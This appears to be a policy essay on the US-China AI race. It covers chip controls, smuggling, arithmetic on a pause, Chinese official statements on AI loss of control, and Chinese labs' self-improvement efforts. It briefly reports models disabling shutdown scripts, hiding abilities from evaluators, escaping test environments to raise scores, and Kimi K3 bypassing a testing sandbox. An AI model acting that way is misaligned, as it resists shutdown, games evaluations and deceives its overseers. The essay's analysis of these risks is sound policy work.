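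Smuggling weakens the controls. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the discrepancy consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 with no smuggling, and ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. Renting chips is simpler than smuggling them and was legal as of May 2026, because the controls covered sales and not remote use. The Financial Times found that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia.

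Distillation also helps close the gap by sparing Chinese developers much of the expense of original research. American companies forbid it, and Anthropic says that Chinese labs, which are barred from holding accounts, open thousands of fraudulent ones. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. That would make sense if American models refuse most requests for working attacks, leaving few to copy.

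Ordinary openness also helps China keep up. Researchers publish methods, engineers change jobs, and a Chinese lab that releases its weights helps every other Chinese lab. Alexander thinks most advances in either country reach the other quickly, through diffusion or theft. This openness may be declining slightly, because the leading Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

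### Anthropic's two futures for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, is the fullest argument that Washington can choose the size of the lead. Anthropic estimated that the lead was then "at least several months" and described two ways it could develop.

In one scenario, Congress and the administration stop the smuggling, close the offshore loophole and punish distillation. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. China doesn't match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or sells China more chips. Chinese models are then only a few months behind, and Beijing makes up for the gap by deploying them faster in its economy and armed forces.

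Anthropic argues that better methods make chips go further but can't replace them, and that finding those methods takes experiments, which also need chips. It expects that as AI does more of the research, an advantage in compute will become an advantage in methods and then a durable lead. It also argues that a close race would tempt companies on both sides to skip safety work, which gives even someone who cares little about national advantage a reason to want a wide lead.

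Anthropic's explanation is open to doubt for several reasons. Anthropic sells the models that Chinese labs copy, so the policies it recommends would protect its business. The explanation is also hard to test at the moment, because a wide gap could be taken as proof that the controls work and a narrow one as proof that they need tightening. The record since May is mixed. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) compared Dario Amodei's estimate that month, that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills, with Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later. The joint British and American test of K3 was consistent with his estimate on hacking. On general ability, though, the gap in months has been nearer the bottom of Anthropic's range than the top, even while the gap in compute appeared to be growing. If smuggling and distillation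 now fall sharply and Chinese models still keep pace through 2027, Anthropic's explanation will be hard to defend.

The paper also doesn't consider an American pause. In both of its futures, American companies go as fast as they can, and the only difference is how fast China follows. But a lead of 12 to 24 months is what a government would want before a pause, and the measures Anthropic recommends for winning would also make pausing easier.

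### Turning a lead into a date

Suppose American developers stop with a lead of L months, and Chinese developers then advance at r times the old American pace. The Chinese developers would catch up after L/r months. With a lead of eight months, which is CAISI's figure and the high end of the range, they would catch up after eight months if r is 1 and after 16 months if r is 0.5.

If the Americans only slow down, to a pace s, the gap closes by r − s months each month and China catches up in L/(r − s) months. With the same eight-month lead, a Chinese pace of 0.8 and an American pace of 0.4, the gap shrinks by 0.4 months every month, so the lead lasts 20 months. If the Americans still move as fast as China after slowing down, China never catches up.

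Alexander's argument about safety rules is best read as a claim that s would stay very close to 1. He looked at laws such as California's SB 53, which require the biggest companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. Testing might cost $25 million for a model that costs at least $25 billion to train, or about a thousandth of the training cost. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the true cost nearer to 1 percent, and he allowed another 1 percent for the next round of laws. With that 2 percent total, an American advantage of ten times China's compute would fall to about 9.8 times. By his rule that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, the lead would shrink by three to six days.

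Alexander's conclusion seems right for the laws he was discussing, but it doesn't apply to a ban, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. He was estimating how much those laws would add to the cost of training runs that still take place. A ban forbids the runs, so a company with ten times its rival's compute would still make no progress. Alexander doesn't claim that his conclusion covers a ban. He notes that most people who favor a pause want a mutual one, and he accepts that China would be a relevant objection to rules strict enough to slow American AI substantially.

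His comparison with chip sales is more useful. He reports that selling China one of Nvidia's better chips would have cut the American advantage in added compute from at least tenfold to about twofold. By his rule, a twofold advantage is worth only four to seven months, so the sale would have shortened the lead by at least most of a year. Voting against a ban therefore doesn't protect the lead if the same legislator then votes for chip sales.

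Parity would still leave China short of superintelligence. On the day it drew level, its models would be about as good as the ones American companies had when they stopped. If superintelligence lies a further D months of progress beyond that point, at the old American pace, China would need (L + D)/r months to get there. With a lead of eight months, another 12 months of progress after parity and a Chinese pace of one half, that is 40 months, of which the last 24 come after parity. Congress would have those two years to notice that the United States had lost the lead and to repeal the ban, although American companies would be restarting with scattered teams and old models.

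The table gives the number of months after an American stop for a short lead and a long one, with D set at 12.

| Chinese pace after the stop (r) | Parity, 3-month lead | Parity, 8-month lead | Superintelligence, 3-month lead | Superintelligence, 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 16 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 32 | 60 | 80 |

Whether the American lead is three months or eight matters less than how fast Chinese developers would work under a ban. If they worked at half pace, that five-month difference would move the date of a Chinese superintelligence by ten months. The difference between full pace and a quarter of it would move the date by 45 to 60 months. Hardly anyone has tried to measure how fast they would work, because there has not yet been a ban.

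Nobody knows D either, and it depends partly on the ban. A law that forbids only superintelligence lets American companies continue until they have almost built it. In the example, they would reach that point after 12 months, with China still eight months behind because it could keep copying their work. If China then slowed to half pace, it would need another 16 months, and would reach superintelligence 28 months from today instead of 40. The later stop keeps America ahead for longer, but it also gives China more American work to copy, so China reaches superintelligence sooner.

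The arithmetic holds only if American companies keep the models they already have. On the stricter reading of the Sanders-Casar Act, which forbids possessing systems with precursor traits, they would have to give some up. The American lead in usable models could then disappear as soon as the ban took effect.

### Would China speed up or slow down alone?

Chinese developers would probably keep progressing quickly until they caught up with American ones. They would know that every ability they were aiming for was possible, because an American company already had it, and they could go on distilling any American model that remained on sale. DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning model in four months, which shows how much following a leader can help.

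Once a Chinese lab caught up with the American labs, it would no longer have the help of following them. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. With nobody ahead, a Chinese lab would have to find those tasks itself and pay for its own failed experiments, with far less compute than the Americans had at that stage. China's six leading AI companies also earn only about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch, so a serious attempt to go further might need state funding, if Beijing wanted one.

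A more realistic estimate therefore uses two paces, one before parity and one after. If Chinese developers covered the eight months of lead at 0.8 of the old American pace, they would draw level after ten months. If they then slowed to 0.3 of that pace, the remaining 12 months of progress would take 40 months, and superintelligence would arrive after 50 months in total. Opponents of a ban would be right that the lead would be gone within a year, but superintelligence would still be more than three years away at that point, as supporters argue.

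Recursive self-improvement could shorten this timeline. At parity, China would have models as good as those that were already speeding up American research when the ban began. If those models let Chinese developers move at twice the old American pace, the final 12 months of progress would take six, and superintelligence would arrive after 16 months instead of 50. There is some evidence that AI is already accelerating frontier progress, but it is limited. METR's estimate for Anthropic's models suggests this acceleration, and Fable 5.2 scored above Epoch's trend, although Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score is a single data point.

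The best reason to expect less than that is China's shortage of chips. If Anthropic is right that discovering better methods takes a lot of compute, automated researchers in China would spend much of their time waiting for machines to run their experiments on. But Washington could ease the shortage by allowing more chip sales. A ban would leave Nvidia with fewer American buyers for its most advanced chips and a stronger reason to lobby for sales to China, which Alexander says it already does constantly. If Washington gave in, it would speed up China's progress just after halting its own.

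## Reading what Chinese officials and scientists say about AI risk

Chips and money limit how fast Chinese developers could go on alone after an American stop. Whether Beijing would want them to build superintelligence is a separate question, and many Americans assume that it would. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. He writes that very intelligent people in the AI industry have told him they are not China experts and then defended American strategy on such grounds.

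The third assumption, in short, is "China won't." The most accessible evidence about it is the many statements by Chinese officials and scientists. Since 2023, officials have described the danger of losing control of AI in increasingly concrete terms, but they have also refused to slow down. Americans who quote only half of this record can make Beijing sound like either a partner or a competitor in a race.

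### How to rank a Chinese text

Chinese texts on AI risk differ in political authority and legal force. Political authority depends on how close the speaker is to Xi Jinping and the Communist Party's Central Committee. Legal force depends on whether an official can punish someone for ignoring the text. A speech by Xi has the most authority but no direct legal force. A regulation from the cyberspace regulator ranks far lower, but officials can use it to take a company's chatbot off the market.

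By authority, the order is roughly this:

1. Xi's speeches and the documents of the Party leadership. They set the direction in general words, which officials further down then reuse.
2. Documents of the State Council, China's cabinet, which turn the direction into tasks for ministries. Statutes come from the National People's Congress, which rarely surprises the leadership.
3. Ministry rules and technical standards. The rules bind companies, whereas most standards and "frameworks" are voluntary.
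4. Party journals and newspapers. Their weight varies with the author: an article by Xi is an instruction, and one by an unknown writer may be only the editors' opinion.
5. Scholars. They have no authority, but their ideas can travel upward. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* borrows a phrase from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, for this source of policy: the "world of ideas."

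Counting documents can mislead because officials reuse phrases. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called for laws and "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control. He had given the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, nearly the same list in April 2025. Two months after the keynote, the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) copied the list into a new edition of its safety guidance, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). All three documents express the same idea. New wording is better evidence, because somebody had to decide to add it.

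### What the official texts say, in order

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. The short, general text calls on developers to keep AI under human control at all times and supports talks at the United Nations on an international body to govern it. It also objects to countries that use monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt AI supply chains, by which Beijing means American export controls. Most of the important Chinese texts on AI safety since then also demand both that AI be kept under control and that other countries stop cutting China off.

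The Politburo session of April 2025 is better evidence of the leadership's priorities, since Xi was addressing his own colleagues, though outsiders have only the official summary. Safety was a real part of the session but not the main one. Xi said that AI brings unprecedented risks and that work on laws should go faster, but much of what he said was about catching up. He wanted China to rely on itself and mobilize national resources to master advanced chips and basic software. He also called for an international governance framework with broad consensus.

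In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan's safety passage covers risk testing, sharing information about threats, and emergency response. Much of the rest is about giving developing countries access to computing, data and training. The plan doesn't cap or forbid any type of model. The organization, based in Shanghai, launched in July 2026, when Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programs over five years. It looks more like a Chinese-led development group than an inspection agency.

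The most specific language on losing control comes from a lower level, in TC260's frameworks. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces how that language developed. In the first edition, published in September 2024, the committee said nobody could rule out future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, added a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence as a step before these, along with a principle of preventing loss of control. An expert commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website described the principle as a guard against dangers to human survival.

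Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treat Framework 2.0 as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. They call TC260, the committee that issued it, the country's most influential AI standards body. Their assessment gives the framework about the right weight. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls it a technical document of the committee, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

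Framework 3.0 came out on September 14, 2026. TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies, under the cyberspace regulator's guidance, according to the state news agency Xinhua's release notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The committee now says AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, in which models improve themselves recursively, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress move beyond human prediction and control. In a box on unexpected behavior, it lists industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, and broke out of test environments into real systems to raise their scores.

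The same framework makes promoting innovation the "first priority." It also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, a few lines below poisoned training data. TC260 published a full English translation alongside the Chinese text, so it evidently wanted foreigners to read it.

Xi has meanwhile adopted the committee's language about losing control of AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, quotes him telling the July 2026 conference that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control." TC260 had been referring to loss of control for two years, whereas the 2023 Initiative had described control as something for developers to preserve. Xi's use of the committee's phrase is stronger evidence of concern than the committee's use of his would be, since nobody below him could have required him to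 use it.

None of this amounted to a wish to slow AI development. In his September essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, presented the danger as largely political. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that he listed six principal risks, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. Chen also named American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, as a danger to Chinese infrastructure. That same week, Beijing dismissed Silicon Valley's warnings as "fearmongering." *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) attributes this to a suspicion that calls to slow AI are an attempt to hold China back.

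The latest statement on AI law came from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. On November 3, 2026, it said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The commission is powerful, but Beijing has made similar promises before. The State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from the 2025 plan. In August 2026, a senior foreign ministry official was still speaking of accelerating "research" into broader legislation.

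### The *Qiushi* essay

The starkest Chinese warning so far appeared on November 16, 2026 in *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even endanger human survival.

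"Intelligence explosion" usually means runaway recursive self-improvement. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a survey of the reaction to the essay, jacquesthibs (2026) points out that some Chinese readers take the term more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, so Qing Yuan may have meant only a period of quick progress. But Qing Yuan also describes AI as able to iterate on itself and says that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution, which favors the stronger meaning.

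According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The regulator's website had already carried a warning about human survival in 2025, and Framework 3.0 tells regulators to act promptly against risks to human survival. In November, the more authoritative outlet widened the audience to include Party officials who would never open a technical standard.

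The essay's authority is less clear. Table.Media's *National security* (2026) says that people generally treat articles in *Qiushi* as political guidelines for the Party. But the byline is not a known leader's, and jacquesthibs allows that some may take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Qing Yuan builds the essay around Xi's July speech but adds the points about survival and an intelligence explosion, which do not appear in the passages quoted from Xi.

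On November 27, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) reprinted the first part of the essay on the journal's website, with the warning intact. This suggests that the editors had not published the warning by mistake, and they would probably have cut it if their superiors had complained. The most cautious conclusion is that the Party leadership tolerates this view in its own journal. Outsiders cannot tell whether the leadership shares it.

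The essay's remedies are much milder than its diagnosis. Qing Yuan complains that governance moves too slowly for the technology and proposes speeding up governance, with AI tools for finding flaws and detecting fakes, but doesn't mention slowing the technology. Qing Yuan does call for safety "red lines" that nobody may cross, without saying where they lie, and also wants room for industry to experiment and respect for each country's right to choose how it regulates.

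Qing Yuan would begin cooperation between rival powers with low-sensitivity subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. This is a strange place to begin if frontier models are already evading their constraints. The essay's explanation is that certain countries have destroyed trust by repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. That could be an honest account of why harder subjects are out of reach, but a government that wanted the controls lifted would also have reason to publish it.

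### What Chinese scientists have signed

Some Chinese scientists have gone much further than their government. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition, and its signatories include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor; Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua University; and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. None of the three is a dissident. In 2024 Xi wrote Yao a public letter of praise. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published a conversation with Zeng titled *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence") (Peng and Zeng 2026).

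The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023, have produced more detailed commitments. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yao and Zhang agreed on red lines for AI. No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Systems should also not seek power by improper means, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about crossing the other lines. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked developers to provide safety assurances before deployment and governments to set verifiable red lines.

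The Beijing list overlaps heavily with the "precursor" traits in the Sanders-Casar bill, so an American negotiator proposing such limits would find Chinese experts who had already endorsed many of them. But the scientists were describing what all developers should accept, not offering Chinese restraint in return for an American law.

Other prominent researchers want safety to keep pace with capability but propose no fixed point at which development should stop. Zhou Bowen, who heads the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed a "45-degree law," under which capability and safety should rise together along the diagonal of a graph. Taken strictly, the rule would require developers to wait whenever safety fell behind. But Zhou allows short departures from the line, so a government could accept his rule and hardly slow down.

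Chinese foreign policy specialists make a separate case for talking with the United States. Xiao Qian's contribution to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a Tsinghua collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, is titled "AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters." State-controlled media also let foreigners argue for slowing down, an argument that officials avoid making. In *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), an interview from The Paper that the *China Youth Daily* website republished, the French policy expert Nicolas Miailhe says the world must slow the race and that Washington and Beijing should first agree on what not to do. He adds that if one side refuses to be bound, others will have little reason to slow down alone.

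Signatures of this kind show that an idea is permitted and that people with access to the leadership believe it, but they are weak evidence of how common the belief is. In both China and the United States, scientists who attend international safety meetings are more worried than most of their colleagues, and a Chinese scientist who thinks the authorities would object may not attend.

### Concern, diplomacy and confidence

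MIRI reads the official statements as a sign of real concern that a treaty could build on. In a memo, it dates China's willingness to take part in global AI governance from 2017 at the latest. The evidence for this reading goes beyond speeches, since in February 2025 China set up CnAISDA, a safety network it presents as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees the network as part of a shift toward more concrete talk of catastrophic risk. The reading also fits the Party's priorities, because rulers who censor chatbots for a stray political remark have an obvious reason to fear a system that ignores everyone's orders. However, MIRI campaigns for a treaty and went looking for promising signals, so it was likely to find some.

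On the other reading, safety language is a diplomatic tool that wins influence among developing countries, makes Washington look reckless, and casts export controls as a threat to humanity's safety. The evidence is that warnings about keeping AI under control are regularly paired with complaints about chips. Right after asking for AI to stay under human control, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept." Sheehan (2024) observed that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied up with geopolitical competition and technological advancement.

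The two readings are compatible. A government can be afraid of AI and still want better chips, just as American companies can believe their own warnings and benefit from them. Knowing that Chinese officials are sincere would also settle less than people on both sides assume, because the officials may be worried and yet confident that they can cope. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue system by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and detaining whoever is responsible.

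This combination of worry and confidence fits the record best. It explains why Beijing keeps adding detail to its warnings without ever proposing to stop, and why it favors monitoring and emergency response as remedies. It is also the most awkward possibility for supporters of a unilateral ban, because a China that fears losing control but trusts its own controls could go on building in good conscience after the Americans had stopped. If China were merely posturing, it might have no interest in superintelligence at all.

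None of the main texts, from the Initiative to the *Qiushi* essay, sets superintelligence as a national goal, which is awkward for opponents of a ban. Beijing has refused to slow AI in general, but it was responding to American proposals that it suspected were a trap. An American law that bound only Americans would be hard to describe as a plot to hold China back. Nobody knows how Beijing would respond to such a law, and its past refusals are weak evidence because the proposals it rejected were so different.

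### Acts that would tell the readings apart

Actions are better evidence than statements of what Beijing believes about AI risk when they require sacrifices that a government interested only in diplomacy would not make. Domestic law is the easiest place to check for them. If Beijing forced its own leading developers to test for loss of control, and gave a regulator the power to stop them, it would give up speed without getting anything from Washington in return.

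So far it has done little of this. The binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment before they offer certain services to the public. The assessment mostly covers the model's output, such as forbidden political content. The rules don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, and a superintelligence project would probably spend most of its time working on such models. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 mentions AI risk monitoring only in general terms.

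China's closest thing to a rule on frontier risk is a set of guidelines on AI agents that its cyberspace regulator and other bodies issued in May 2026. According to AsiaOne, the guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, and they name "operational loss of control" as a risk. They also leave the final decision to the user. The guidelines are useful, but they govern how companies manage agents and don't limit how capable a model may become.

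China plans to write guidelines on catastrophic AI risk. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) quotes TC260's call for "consensus-based guidelines" and notes that the committee's framework covers both weapons misuse and loss of control. Framework 3.0 still lists the guidelines as something to study. By contrast, the testing and disclosure duties in California's SB 53 already apply, so on paper California regulates its frontier companies more strictly on catastrophic risk than Beijing regulates its own.

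Enforcement would be stronger evidence than a statute that China takes AI risk seriously. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. A month later, TC260 described this kind of behavior in its box on autonomous models. If the Chinese regulator delayed a leading company's next model over such a failure, the decision would be hard to explain as diplomacy, particularly if it stayed out of the English-language press.

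A third test is whether Beijing will discuss loss of control without first asking for chips. Miailhe suggests starting by monitoring safety incidents and responding to them jointly, which would require little trust on either side. A government that believed its own warnings should find this more urgent than cooperation on weather forecasts. If Beijing raised the subject only when export controls were under negotiation, and dropped it once Washington had relaxed them, the diplomatic reading would look right.

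Inspection would be the most demanding test of Beijing's sincerity about AI risk. China's standards let developers hire outside assessors, but AsiaOne reports that Beijing has not proposed the kind of independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic advocates. Accepting foreign inspectors at large data centers would be strong evidence of sincerity, but refusing them would show little by itself, since a sincere government might refuse out of fear of spying.

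The promised AI law is likely to provide the first real evidence. When a draft appears, readers can check whether it covers models that a company uses only internally, whether it requires testing for loss of control, and whether it lets anyone order a halt to a training run. A law that dealt only with content, labels and consumer complaints would leave Chinese developers as free to build superintelligence as they are today.

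## Judging whether China is trying to build superintelligence

Until a Chinese AI law exists, the best evidence about what China would build is how its ministries and companies use their money and chips. Beijing's main AI program aims to get existing AI into wider use. But DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot have named AGI as a goal, and Zhipu and Tencent already use AI models to improve their own AI systems. People who say China is racing usually mean the companies, while those who deny it usually mean the government.

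### What Beijing sets targets for

The main policy is AI Plus, which dates from August 2025. The cabinet's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) calls for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The devices include AI-equipped phones, cars and household appliances, so China could probably meet both targets with models no better than today's. Neither target concerns how capable the best model should be. A companion plan for factories, available in English as CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for selecting 1,000 "benchmark enterprises."

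The current five-year plan, which runs to 2030, continues in this direction. In their October 2025 proposals for the plan, Party leaders called for fully carrying out AI Plus and taking the lead in industrial uses of AI. They also called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and basic software.

Many specialists conclude that China's government is not aiming for AGI. Chan told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI as a powerful general-purpose technology (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). Matt Sheehan told Thompson in September that Xi sees AI as "an across-the-board enabler" of many industries. He added that Americans tend to treat every new result as a clue to whether AGI is near, and that China's leaders don't. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) made a similar case.

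AI Plus does contain clauses that a government racing to build superintelligence would want, including calls for better AI chips, new model architectures, long-term capital and breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. But cheap AI for factories also needs chips and clusters, and the same document calls for computing that is "accessible to all." A government preparing one enormous project would instead have to take compute away from most users.

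Chinese state money is also funding frontier AI. According to *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026), the national AI industry fund joined DeepSeek's first outside funding round in June 2026, which raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion). This was not a state takeover, since DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was the largest single investor, putting in about 20 billion yuan himself. But the government now has a financial interest in a company that says it works only on AGI.

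It is less clear whether diffusion is succeeding. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys disagree about which country has adopted more AI. In a July 2024 survey, 83 percent of Chinese organizations and 65 percent of American ones said they used generative AI. Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, warns that China may be the first country to face the labor market effects of rapid adoption. If the program disappointed, Beijing might lose enthusiasm for AI or look for bigger returns at the frontier. Its current preference for diffusion could therefore change within a few years.

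### What the companies say they are building

The most detailed account of a Chinese company's goals is a leaked record of a May 2026 meeting at which DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng spoke to investors for almost four hours. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the record. DeepSeek has not confirmed it, according to *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (EconoTimes, 2026).

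Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only on the main line to AGI and that its products are by-products. He compared progress to a staircase, where last year's step was chain of thought, the technique behind reasoning models such as R1, and this year's is agents. The next step is continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet elsewhere, reports that he predicted a "gradual singularity" after that, when models can do everything people can, including developing more advanced AI. He also said that DeepSeek builds its models to be useful to its own developers first, because that is the fastest way to AGI.

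Liang probably means what he said, though founders often talk like this when they want money and DeepSeek was about to raise some. He also told the investors that a full turn to commerce was a long way off, which would be an odd thing to say just to attract them, and he backed the plan with a great deal of his own money.

Other companies have said less. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would pave the way for superintelligence, which could produce "super scientists," according to *China lags behind US at AI frontier but could quickly catch up*. The law firm that advised Zhipu on its stock market listing says Zhipu's "ultimate goal" is AGI (Linklaters, 2026). Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another of Thompson's interviewees, says Moonshot's goal is AGI too. He calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese companies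 take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe.

His view has become easier to defend. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Liang and Wu as exceptions among Chinese developers, most of whom talk less about AGI as a turning point in history. At least Zhipu and Moonshot are now exceptions too, though Wu's explicit interest in superintelligence still seems unusual. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are becoming convinced of AGI but not of superintelligence. That distinction may not last, because a company whose models could do all of its researchers' work would have little commercial reason to stop there.

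### Models that help to build their successors

Zhipu has gone furthest in turning self-improvement into a business plan. In September 2026 it told the Hong Kong stock exchange how it would spend about HK$39.3 billion from a sale of shares and bonds. 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* reports that about 60 percent would go to the next GLM model, computing infrastructure and a system that Zhipu calls "fully self-training." Each GLM model would train in an environment the previous one built. The older model would produce and filter training data, create practice tasks and ways to check the answers, and improve the software that runs on the chips. People would still spot-check the data.

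The 60 percent comes to about HK$23.5 billion ($3 billion), which Zhipu expects to spend by the middle of 2028. That is less than half a percent of the $650 billion in AI spending that four American companies have announced for a single year, according to Brookings. Some of Zhipu's money will also pay for ordinary training and data centers, so even less will go to self-improvement.

Five days after the announcement, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, described an early result. The company was moving its GLM-5.3-Flash model onto Chinese-made chips, and an agent running on GLM-5.3 did much of the engineering, though people still set the goals and reviewed every high-risk change. In two weeks the system's output rose to 3.2 times its starting level. In one repair, the agent traced a delay across two programming languages and cut the time lost to data transfers from more than 30 percent to less than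 1 percent. Tang said Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop" already existed, according to AI普瑞斯's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026).

Speeding up software suits AI agents unusually well because a test can quickly show whether a change helped. But Tang found that agents got stuck mostly because they couldn't tell why performance had dropped, and his engineers had to build lightweight, local checks for them. Choosing a promising research direction gives much slower feedback, and Zhipu has not shown that its models can do it.

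Tencent's work is also promising but small in scale. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea," according to jacquesthibs. The company says that its flagship model, Hy4, took part in its own development from start to finish. In October, Tencent published a method for teaching a model to work at a computer's command line:

1. The model attempts tasks, and the system keeps only the attempts that pass every check.
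2. The model turns each success into written instructions.
3. A separate agent checks that the instructions don't give away the answer.
4. The model repeats the task from a clean start, using the instructions, and has to pass again.

After two rounds of this and a further refining stage, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a demanding test, rose from zero to 19.84 percent, about level with two of the smaller American models. But 字母榜's *用阿里当基座，腾讯混元实现了“小RSI”* (2026) points out that the researchers had tried the method on only one model and had not repeated the training to see whether the result held. That model has 27 billion parameters, while Hy4 has around 700 billion.

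Officials have heard about this line of research. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads model development at Xiaomi, told a state-backed forum in March, with policymakers in the audience, that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the next year.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks most Chinese researchers imagine a slower path to AGI. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, she describes AGI that learns from the physical world through robots, which suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips. She may be right about the research community as a whole. But Liang puts robots after self-improving software in his sequence of steps, and Zhipu's plan focuses on data, practice tasks and code. The Chinese companies closest to the frontier seem to be taking much the same route as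 American ones.

For legislators, this bears most directly on Casar's narrower ban. If Congress outlawed recursive self-improvement only for American companies, it would forbid them from doing what Zhipu has promised its shareholders it will do. For recursive self-improvement, the assumption that China would carry on is already close to true.

### Chips and the possibility of a hidden project

Zhipu's migration is also the best recent evidence about Chinese chips. The company served GLM-5.3-Flash to users from more than 100,000 domestic accelerators, at close to the cost of mainstream Nvidia chips, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026). The engineers had to work around limited memory, slow connections between chips and missing software. These weaknesses matter more in training, when thousands of chips must constantly exchange data, so running a model cheaply on domestic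 chips doesn't show that Zhipu could train a frontier model on them.

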